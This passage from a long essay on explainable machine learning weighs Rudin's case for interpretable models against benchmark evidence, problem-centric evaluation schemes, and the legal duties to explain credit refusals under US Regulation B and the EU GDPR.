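Rudin has a general argument for why readable models should often be accurate enough. The Rashomon set of a dataset contains all the models that perform almost as well as the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. In symbols, for a class of models *F* whose best member is *f*\*, it is

{ *f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*\*) + ε },

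where ε is the loss of accuracy one is willing to accept.

Because a dataset is finite, many different models may fit it about equally well. Rudin argues that if these models are numerous and varied, some are probably close to simple models, which are then likely to fit the data about as well. Algorithms as different as random forests and neural networks often perform similarly on the same data, which Rudin takes as a sign that many such models often exist.

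This is a reason to expect a readable model, but it doesn't prove that one exists for a given problem. Even if one exists, finding it can be computationally very hard. The practical test is to try to build one, and Rudin proposes rules that would make organisations do so. One would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

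A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for the people being judged, because two models with the same overall accuracy can make different predictions about the same defendant. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage, since an expert can pick the model that makes most sense or add requirements without losing accuracy. But overall accuracy doesn't show which people the errors affect. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares interpretable models that different algorithms fitted to the same data, and finds that those using fewer features often do worse on minority classes, the outcomes with few examples. The simplest model in the set may therefore be a bad choice for unusual cases.

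### How this view fits into the dispute

The stakes of a decision determine when Rudin's advice applies, even though the advice is about what type of model to use and so looks model-centric. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also distinguishes high-stakes from low-stakes decisions, and notes that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements. Chen and colleagues, in the 2021 survey of interpretable machine learning that Rudin co-wrote, qualify the principle by saying that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models "if possible".

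Readability also depends on the domain. Rudin often favours models with few features for tabular data, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, but using only a few pixels of a photograph would make no sense. In credit, a model may need to follow patterns that lenders consider reasonable. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) built a scorecard, the kind of simple points table that credit rules favour. The instructions for their dataset required the risk of default to move in only one direction as the time since a customer's last missed payment grew. The data didn't quite fit, so they merged two time bands by hand.

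Rudin doubts that reviews of interpretability make sense, because each domain needs its own measure of interpretability, just as it has its own measures of accuracy. This is close to the problem-centric view, but Rudin pays less attention to the different questions people ask about a model. The opinion article *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, in Communications of the ACM, objects that people without technical training still need someone to translate a readable model for them. A defendant could follow the CORELS list without help, but a scorecard with 16 variables might be harder.

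### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved its predictions more by examining the models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Its most accurate models were simple ones built after several rounds of such corrections.

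Black boxes have also shown little or no accuracy advantage on credit data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that black boxes did no better on these data. Bücker and colleagues later used the same 10,459 customer records and found that complex models were only slightly more accurate than their scorecard. A logistic regression that fits a smooth curve to each continuous feature performed best, and it is fairly easy to read. Unlike Rudin, Bücker and colleagues think explanation methods can make complex models about as interpretable as a scorecard, and they expect the advantage of complex models to grow as lenders start using data such as bank transactions.

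Much of the recent evidence concerns additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₘ(*x*ₘ).

A reader can plot each curve in an additive model and see, for example, how the risk of default changes with income. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds its curves from many small trees and can add terms for pairs of features. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues compared five additive models with six traditional ones and found no strict trade-off between readability and performance, in an earlier study that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarised. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) examined the same question with newer additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe the results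 as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

A larger benchmark is less favourable to the EBM. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets and ranked them by Elo rating. After tuning, the EBM scored 1236, compared with 882 for a linear model and 1475 for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. CatBoost should therefore beat the EBM about four times out of five.

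Elo ratings show how often a model wins, but not by how much. The table gives the results of four tuned models on six of the tasks. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a customer who defaults, above a random negative one, so higher is better. RMSE measures the typical size of an error, so lower is better. TabM is a neural network.

| Task | Measure | Linear | EBM | CatBoost | TabM |
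|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| German credit risk | AUC | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Customer churn | AUC | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.923 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | AUC | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Concrete strength | RMSE | 8.16 | 4.43 | 4.23 | 4.27 |
| Aerofoil noise | RMSE | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.33 | 1.15 |

On credit card default, the task closest to the loan example, TabM correctly orders five more pairs of customers per thousand than the EBM does. The EBM does slightly better than both black boxes on customer churn, but its typical error on aerofoil noise is almost 50% larger than CatBoost's. The choice of readable model also matters, because the linear model does much worse than the EBM on most of these tasks.

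Black boxes have improved since then. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance, largely on artificial tables, so that it can make predictions for a new table without the usual training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1866 for its model on TabArena's datasets, against 1404 for a tuned and ensembled LightGBM, another tree model. In 2025, the best method on each dataset had an error on average 8.3% lower than that LightGBM's, and by September 2026 it was 16.4% lower. The tuned EBM was already 15.0% behind the best method in 2025. Prior Labs do not list a new figure for it, but the gap must have grown if the best methods have improved and the EBM has not. These percentages can exaggerate small differences, because when a task is nearly solved, a tiny change in AUC removes a large share of the remaining error.

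The claim that accuracy and readability need not conflict still holds for many tasks, but the broader claim by Chen and colleagues, that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy, no longer fits the benchmark results. Rudin's best reply is that benchmarks use fixed datasets, whereas a team working on a real problem can read its model, correct the data and try again. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models without reworking the features, and that reworking them could change the ranking.

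A hospital might also need a model that works on patients from places not covered by its training data. Prior Labs report that tuned neural networks still perform best when the test cases come from a different group or a later period than the training cases, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals when the tables are not too large. Those neural networks are black boxes too, so these results don't support Rudin's case.

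Some researchers are trying to make the newer models interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beats standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, though it does slightly worse than XGBoost, a tree-based model, on some.

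Explanations of a black box may also miss less of its behaviour than Rudin fears. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. It then turns explanations of the black box into predictors to measure how much of its behaviour they capture. The gap between these predictors and the black box was small on the study's datasets, but it comes from features that depend on each other, so it could be larger where features are strongly correlated.

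Readable models can take more work to build. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very small models took significantly longer to train. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. For predicting categories, no method was reliably better than the others, so a developer may have to try several. Rudin accepts that this takes time and expertise, but argues that when the stakes are high, the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model.

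### When readable models are large or biased

In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) call the division of models into transparent ones and black boxes "false and harmful". They consider it false because even a linear model or decision tree becomes difficult to analyse with as few as ten parameters, and many models in use have hundreds or thousands. They consider it harmful because it suggests that transparent models are correct and free of bias. They would use explanation methods on both kinds of model.

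Rudin agrees that readability comes in degrees, and methods such as CORELS keep models small by penalizing each additional rule. Rudin also argues that a large model can still give short explanations. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if an applicant meets any one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades". To explain a refusal, the bank needs to show the applicant only one condition they met. However, the applicant might correct that problem and then be refused under another condition. An auditor checking the whole model would still have to read hundreds of conditions.

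The first rule in the CORELS list predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record. Many people would find that unfair, and they can see it immediately, which supports Rudin's claim that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model. But no one can tell from the rules whether the arrest records behind them measure crime fairly. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces a readable rule-based model, warns that its rules may reflect bias or quirks of measurement, and that users should not treat them as diagnostic thresholds until domain experts have checked them.

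Rudin also concedes that an explanation can sometimes expose a model's faults. A neural network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain kind of machine. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this, "or even an explainable model". So an imperfect explanation can be good enough for finding a fault, even if it is not good enough to justify a prison sentence. Biecek and Samek mainly want explanation methods for finding faults, and Rudin's objections are more convincing against using them to justify decisions.

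Testing a model may not be an adequate substitute for understanding it. The article in Communications of the ACM describes a choice between two spaceships that Cassie Kozyrkov of Google put to an audience in 2018. One comes with exact equations for how it works but has never flown. Nobody knows how the other works, but it has flown safely for years. Many people would board the second. The X-ray network shows the risk of relying on a track record, because a model can pass its tests and then fail when a hospital buys new equipment.

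### Images and language

Short rules and scoring tables do not work on raw pixels, so for images Rudin relies on another kind of readable model, a neural network with an added layer of prototypes. The prototypes are parts of the training images that the network picks out during training as typical of each class, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how similar parts of it are to the prototypes and adds up the evidence for each species. It can show the user the prototypes it compared, and these comparisons actually determine its answer. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from.

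Chen and colleagues go further and see no reason to expect an interpretable robotic surgeon to perform worse than a black box. This seems too confident. A prototype network shows that it rated two birds' heads as similar, but it calculates that similarity with ordinary neural-network layers, which a person can't read. The user might think the network is comparing beak shape when it is responding to background colour.

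Rudin's paper offers no comparable design for language tasks. A hospital that wants doctors' notes summarised can't use a scoring table, so it must either use a model that nobody can fully understand or leave the work to people.

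## The case for starting from the use and the person

A bank that takes Rudin's advice and uses a readable model still has to decide what to tell applicants it rejects. Supporters of problem-centric explainability start with that decision, and some have proposed ways to make it and test the result.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim objected in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that researchers judged explanations by "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher might declare a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists, then look for the best model in that class. This left open whether all rule lists are equally easy to understand and whether every application needs the same thing from them.

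Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. A bank may want a fair model but be unable to list every kind of unfairness in advance, so someone has to look at the model's reasons. A machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because people understand the problem well and have tested the solutions. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish an incomplete specification from uncertainty, which engineers can measure and allow for. An explanation's content should therefore depend on what the specification leaves out.

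They propose three levels at which to evaluate explanations:

- In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of an explanation while researchers count their errors. A good baseline is how much explanations written by other people help.
- In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what change to the input would change the output.
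- A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It measures a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a list. This makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one, though it also suits immature methods and cases where experiments would be unethical.

The levels can give different results for the loan explanations. An attribution with two numbers scores well on brevity, and volunteers might use it successfully to guess whether the model would approve an invented applicant. But it could do badly if researchers followed real applicants to see how many later qualified for a loan.

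Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who claim to help doctors need to test their method with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task, while researchers who claim to have a faster way to compute Shapley values don't need user tests. This rule allows purely technical work, as long as nobody presents it as proof that users benefit.

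### Methods as diagnostic tools

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen and colleagues compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart-rate monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither lets a doctor "understand" a person's health. Chen and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation method as a possible diagnostic until tests show what it can detect.

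Their taxonomy has one part for methods and another for uses. The methods part first divides explanations into those about features and those about training examples. Explanations about features can be attributions, counterfactuals or approximations by a simpler model. These three kinds and explanations about training examples can each be local or global, which makes eight technical objectives.

Naming an objective doesn't fully specify an explanation. A counterfactual also needs a measure of how difficult each change is, and an attribution needs a baseline. Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of the features. Compared with the average applicant, the refused loan applicant lost 0.8 points for income and 0.2 for debt. If the bank instead compares the applicant with approved applicants of the same age, whose income averages 35 and debt averages 2, income contributes 0.04 × (30 − 35)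 = −0.2 and debt contributes −0.10 × (10 − 2) = −0.8.

The uses part of Chen and colleagues' diagram starts with broad goals, such as debugging a model or helping people change a decision, and divides them into "target use cases" narrow enough to test. They leave much of this part empty. They draw a cloud between the methods and the uses because researchers have established few links between particular methods and particular uses. Readable models have no separate branch. Chen and colleagues write that whether an explanation comes from the model itself or from a separate procedure may affect its quality, but not how people should use or evaluate it. Someone who proposes a readable model, such as a scoring table, would therefore also have to state which objective it serves.

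They propose a three-step workflow to fill in the cloud. They illustrate it with an invented example in which a data scientist wants to debug a model that finds objects in photographs.

1. The data scientist and a researcher define the problem. "Debugging" is too broad, and in conversation it emerges that the data scientist fears the model reports a tennis racket whenever it sees a person. Their target is to detect when a model relies on an object that often appears with the one it should find. They set aside objects that rarely appear together, since this needs a different test.
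2. They select methods. They first check that a simpler tool, such as the model's own confidence score, won't do. If earlier studies have found methods that work for a similar use, they start with those. Here there are none, so they choose by technical objective. They reject local approximations, because small changes to pixel values mean little to a person. They pick a counterfactual method that finds which regions of the image must change before the model stops reporting a racket, and compare it with Grad-CAM. They show both results as heat maps, which assumes that the regions that change most are also the most important.
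3. They evaluate the methods, starting with whether each does what it claims to do technically. Then they train some models on photographs with a planted correlation and others on photographs without one, and measure whether the explanations tell the models apart. Finally, they ask data scientists to use the explanations to identify the faulty models.

The order of the tests helps locate a failure. If the explanations can't separate the faulty models even in the simulation, the method is at fault. If they can, but the data scientists still choose wrongly, the problem is probably how people read the heat maps.

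Nobody ran the example, so it has no results. Chen and colleagues also chose an easy case. Their data scientist understands both machine learning and the task, so the conversation in the first step goes smoothly. A loan applicant would find it much harder to turn a worry into a testable use case.

### From a question to a method

Letting people ask questions in ordinary language can make that step easier. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) listed the available kinds of explanation and worked out which questions each could answer. Three of the nine categories in their question bank cover the training data, the output and the model's performance. The other six cover how the model works overall, why it made this prediction, why it didn't make another, what would happen if the input changed, how to get a different prediction ("how to be that"), and what could change without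 altering the prediction ("how to still be this").

They then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM, who worked on 16 AI products. The interviews yielded 170 questions that users might ask, and the bank already covered 124 of them. Another 22 were too specific to one product, such as a request to summarise an article. The remaining 24 led to new entries, for example on how a system changes over time.

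The practitioners often ranked "why" questions first. They repeatedly ranked questions about performance last, which surprised the researchers. Only three of the 170 questions were about what would change a prediction, which is surprisingly few given how often researchers use the example of a refused loan applicant. But the products mostly supported professionals such as doctors and analysts, and few commercial products offered counterfactuals, so users may not have known they could ask for them. The answers also came from designers rather than users. A bank that copied this ranking could easily neglect the question its applicants care about most.

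In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned a bank of users' questions about AI into a design procedure. Designers collect questions from users and ask why each one matters to them. They group the questions and decide which to answer first. They then work with engineers to match each group to candidate techniques, using a guide that lists, for example, SHAP under "why" and counterfactual methods under "how to be that". At this step, the team may also change the model if they find that a simpler one answers the questions better. They then build a design, test it against what the users wanted, and revise it.

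A team used this procedure for a neural network that predicts which patients are at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses asked 54 questions. One of them asked 12, including why a patient was at risk, what change to the patient's care might help, and which medical conditions the patients in the training data had. Answering these three questions requires an attribution, a counterfactual and a description of the data, so even one user with one job can need several kinds of explanation.

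Other proposals start with the person. Markus Langer and colleagues published a model in 2021 in which an explanation method succeeds to the extent that it satisfies what stakeholders want, which they call desiderata. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, lists the five groups in the model with examples of their aims:

- Users want a system they can use and trust.
- Developers want to verify the system and improve its performance.
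- Affected parties want fairness.
- Deployers, the organisations that put a system into use, want people to accept it and want to comply with the law.
- Regulators want trustworthiness and accountability.

Each desideratum involves both whether a system meets it and whether the person concerned can tell. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies the model to the construction industry, gives the example of a manager with an AI tool that assesses safety risks. It matters both that the tool is reliable and that the manager can tell whether it is. An explanation may help the manager judge the tool's reliability without changing how reliable it is.

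*How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) proposes using two cards to match methods to stakeholders' needs. An "ID card" for each method records which models and data it works on, what it produces, how fast it runs and how much its results vary. A second card records what a stakeholder needs. The questionnaire used to help fill it in includes questions such as whether the person wants to know how to change the decision, how long they have to read the explanation, and whether the company can reveal the model's logic. An expert then compares the cards and writes down the reasons for the choice.

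Vermeire and colleagues deliberately leave needs off a method's ID card, because a label such as "protects privacy" could refer to the model in one use and to other customers' records in another. They also say that no general rule leads from needs to properties, because one property can serve several needs and one need can depend on several seemingly unrelated properties. The card does include the usual model-centric facts, such as whether a method is model-agnostic, so the inventory that defenders of taxonomies want is half of the procedure.

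*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) reduces the process to asking who needs an explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. It sorts people into developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients and customers. Its tables list suggested methods and formats for each group.

### Three explanations of one refusal

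Suppose the bank follows the procedure of Liao and colleagues for its loan formula, score = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt, and interviews an applicant, a loan officer and a model validator, who checks whether the bank should keep using the model. The questions here are invented but plausible for people in these positions.

| Person | Question | Purpose | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | How could I get the loan? | To decide what to change | Reduce debt to 2, raise income to 50, or do some of each |
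| Loan officer | Why did the model refuse this person? | To decide which figures to check | Compared with the average applicant, −0.8 for income and −0.2 for debt |
| Model validator | How does the model decide in general? | To decide whether the bank should keep using it | It approves anyone whose income is at least 25 + 2.5 × debt |

The applicant gets the counterfactual and the loan officer gets the attribution, while the validator's explanation covers every possible applicant. It shows that nobody with an income below 25 can get a loan, even with no debt, which the other two explanations don't reveal. The validator also needs to know how many approved customers default and whether the training data included people like those now applying, neither of which can be learned by analyzing the formula.

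Asking about the purpose makes the explanations more useful. An applicant who can pay off only 3 of their debt this year needs an income of 42.5, because 0.04 × 42.5 − 0.10 × 7 = 1.0. A loan officer may instead suspect that the applicant's recorded income leaves out some overtime pay, which makes "how to still be this" the relevant question. With the debt unchanged, the model would refuse the applicant at any income below 50, so the officer can ignore a few thousand in missing pay. From the attribution, the officer could tell that income was the first thing to check, but not how large an error would matter.

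Dhar and colleagues' scheme gives a different result. Their table lists counterfactuals as a good fit for operators, validators and subjects, so the loan officer and the applicant would both get one. It lists LIME and SHAP for developers and validators. Yet in their worked example, a hospital doctor, who is an operator, gets a bar chart of SHAP values. This is not exactly a contradiction, because they describe the table as starting points. But a bank that relied only on the table would give its loan officer a different explanation from a bank that asked the officer.

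### Explanation relative to a purpose

Yao argues on philosophical grounds that we should expect such differences. Yao uses the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X would change Y or how likely it is. On this account, a good explanation identifies causes that someone could change to make the difference they care about, so people who care about different changes need to know about different causes. More detail isn't always better. For example, a description of every electron in a computer would be a poor explanation of what a program does.

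Yao distinguishes four types of explanation and would judge each by its own standard. A diagnostic-explanation identifies what in the model led to a particular output. An expectation-explanation describes what the model will generally do, for instance that more debt never raises the loan score. An explication-explanation makes an output understandable to a particular person. A role-explanation justifies using the model in its social setting and covers who reviews its decisions. LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps all provide diagnostic-explanations.

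Air crash investigations show why model-centric explanations may not be enough. The flight recorder can reveal what the plane was doing before it crashed, but investigators also examine the crew, the maintenance and the regulations, and recommend ways to prevent another accident. Yao therefore suggests calling methods such as LIME "AI Model Diagnostics". Chen and colleagues chose a similar name because they want evidence of what each tool detects, whereas Yao's concern is that these tools explain only the model, which would be true even if they all worked perfectly.

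*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion from a more general principle, that people who want to know something ought to choose means that suit their ends. On this account, "SHAP is a good explanation method" is incomplete because it leaves out the goal, just as "this is a good tool" does. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensors, a passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage.

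These arguments make a strong case for deciding what question an explanation should answer before judging it, but the choice of method still depends partly on the model. An explanation must also be true, whatever its purpose. Yao requires an explanation that people find understandable to rest on an accurate account of how the model works.

### Whether a role predicts what someone needs

Fitting explanations to people requires describing those people, and published groupings differ. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that the IEEE P7001 standard also has five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Unlike Langer's list, this one includes accident investigators but not developers. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses three groups and reserves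 the word "stakeholders" for one of them, which includes banks, policymakers and investors. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021), a case study of AI in healthcare, found different needs among the development team, subject experts, decision makers and the audience.

Some of these differences are harmless, since it makes sense for a standard concerned with safety to include accident investigators. A more serious problem is that people with the same role can need different things. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) studied what people in two factories wanted from an AI system that makes suggestions to machine operators. Some roles seemed to have different needs in the two factories. A director expected only data scientists to want to analyse the full model, but process engineers wanted to as well. Dhar and colleagues similarly note that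 a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor may have very different amounts of time for an explanation.

The interviews by Liao and colleagues suggest why roles predict so little. What users wanted to know also depended on their reason for asking, the stage at which they were using the system, the kind of data or algorithm, and how urgent or important the decision was. Roles are useful for deciding whom to interview but are a weak substitute for the interview, so proposals that begin with questions have an advantage here over those that begin with a table of roles.

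Users may also ask questions that current algorithms can't answer. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) imagine a user called Alice whose spam filter has flagged an email. She might ask why the filter flagged it, how the filter works, or what distinguishes spam from normal email. They argue that current algorithms can answer only questions that reduce to how to represent the model as a simple function of inputs that people understand. Alice's last question is about email rather than the filter, so a perfect explanation of a bad filter would answer it wrongly. Similarly, the bank can explain how its formula treats debt without showing whether people with more debt are really more likely to default.

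The question bank began with questions that existing algorithms could answer. The interviews added others, but the method still starts partly from the available tools, so a team that uses the bank as a checklist could miss a need that no current method meets.

### Recommendations without tests

Most of these schemes rely on expert judgement. Four experts reviewed the table in *Questioning the AI* that connects methods to questions, and five data scientists and researchers commented on the later guide. Vermeire and colleagues had tried their cards on some real cases by the time they published them, but had not yet matched needs to methods and checked the results with stakeholders. Dhar and colleagues leave testing with real users to future work, and their hospital example is a thought experiment.

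A claim that a scheme helps users needs more evidence than that under Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule. A guide that recommends counterfactuals to loan applicants should be tested with loan applicants and compared with what they would have done without it. Asking people whether they like an explanation isn't enough. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* cites a 1978 psychology experiment in which people were satisfied with empty information as long as it had the form of an explanation. Researchers have tested whether explanations improve decisions, but their experiments have included few of the schemes described here.

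People who use explanation methods see a need for better ones. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on language models, and 73% of them reported low satisfaction with current methods. The interviews also pointed to a need for explanations tailored to each group of stakeholders. The sample is small, and dissatisfaction with current methods doesn't show that tailored explanations would satisfy people.

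### The cost of designing for each use

Finding out what people want can take fairly little time. The hospital team held nine interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each. But designers told Liao and colleagues that product teams with a release date were reluctant to spend time on explanations. Some doctors also cared more about an uninterrupted workflow than about having more to read.

Testing explanations for a particular use takes more work, and the results may not carry over to another use. Vermeire and colleagues see a dilemma in existing templates for describing methods. A description general enough for every use may be too vague to help with any, but if a team writes one for a single use, the next team has to start again.

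Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way out. They imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a score in each cell for how well the method worked on the task. Filling in every cell would be very expensive. But if a few underlying factors explain most of the scores, researchers could estimate the rest, much as a film website predicts ratings from what similar viewers liked. In symbols, the score of method *j* on task *i* would be roughly

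*s*ᵢⱼ ≈ *a*ᵢ₁*b*₁ⱼ + *a*ᵢ₂*b*₂ⱼ + … + *a*ᵢₖ*b*ₖⱼ,

where the *a*'s describe what the task needs and the *b*'s describe what the method offers on each of *k* factors. With 100 tasks and 20 methods, the table has 2,000 cells. If three factors are enough, researchers need to estimate only (100 + 20) × 3 = 360 numbers.

They suggest that the factors for tasks might include whether the user needs to understand one case or a general pattern, how much time and expertise the user has, and what the problem specification leaves out. A nurse trying to prevent an error at the bedside and a moderator checking a social media post both have to judge one case quickly, so they might need similar explanations. The factors for methods might include how many pieces of information an explanation contains and whether those pieces are raw features or ideas the user already knows. Researchers could test these guesses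 in simplified experiments with lay people before paying for studies with experts. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes using such factors even earlier, by finding out what a task requires and designing the algorithm to meet those requirements.

The proposal gives problem-centric research a way to accumulate knowledge, but only if tasks have enough in common. A bank could learn from a hospital's experiments if time and expertise explain most of the differences, but it will have to run its own experiments if small details of a task matter more.

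## The case for starting from the law of the domain

In lending, as in other regulated fields, the law already gives particular people a right to particular information and often makes clear what that information is for, so a bank doesn't have to learn everything from interviews. A bank that starts from the law lists its legal duties first and then looks for methods that can meet them. This approach is still problem-centric, but legislators and judges, rather than designers, define the problem.

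Legal duties protect applicants who would never think to ask a question, and a product team can't drop those duties to meet a release date. They also give people a standard for judging an explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) treats comprehensibility as both a quality of the explanation and something people need to use their rights.

The refused loan applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, has different rights in different places.

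### Specific reasons under US credit law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires a lender that refuses credit to give its principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failing score, according to the wording quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

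Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The commentary doesn't require a particular method for selecting the reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose people who only just pass at this bank have an average income of 40 and an average debt of 5.5.

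| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 40 | 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Income is the main reason in the first comparison, but debt ranks slightly above income in the second. This bank would probably list both. But if a model has 20 factors and the notice has room for four, the choice of comparison group can affect which four are listed.

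For this formula, the points an applicant loses against the average of all applicants are the applicant's SHAP values with the sign reversed, so SHAP can meet the duty. A neural network doesn't give each factor a separate score, so neither method applies to it directly. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar". A lender could use SHAP with the same comparison groups, but it would have to claim that the results are similar to those of methods it can't apply directly to the network.

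LIME is riskier because its surrogate may give weight to a factor that the model ignores, as may have happened with race in ProPublica's model of COMPAS. A single counterfactual can also fail, because a notice that told the applicant only to reduce their debt to 2 would leave out income, a principal reason in either comparison. With a short rule list of the kind Rudin recommends, the bank could name the factors in the rule that led to the refusal.

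Sometimes the model is the wrong thing to explain. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses them after reading the file, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored the same factors. If the score is inconclusive and the officer decides, the reasons must come from both stages. SHAP values could be perfectly faithful to the model and still give the wrong reasons for the refusal.

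Credit scores that lenders buy cause a similar problem. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on such a score must disclose it and the main factors that lowered it. The CFPB's commentary says that listing those factors doesn't satisfy the ECOA, because the lender must also give its own reasons for refusing credit.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on these notices on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders using complex algorithms had to give specific and accurate reasons, even if the algorithm made this difficult. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders would need to validate the approximation. The second circular, from 2023, told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if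 it didn't contain their actual reasons.

Lenders now have less guidance on how to apply the rule to machine learning, but the commentary still requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a decision. The CFPB also says, in the notes on its sample forms, that ticking the closest reason on the list isn't enough. A lender that considers only references from banks, for example, should write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

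In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule amending Regulation B, and the rule took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notices. One does affect what an applicant can do with a reason, because it removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that looked neutral but disadvantaged a protected group. A lawsuit in Washington, D.C. seeks to overturn the rule, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*.

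Suppose a notice gives "rental history" as a reason. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An applicant who suspected this could previously have argued that the factor had an unfair effect, whatever the bank intended. Under the new rule, the ECOA no longer supports that argument, so the same notice is less useful to the applicant.

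### Meaningful information under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Legal scholars disagreed about whether this included a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears in the preamble but not in the relevant articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025.

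A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her little beyond her score, which suggested that her credit was very good, and the fact that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

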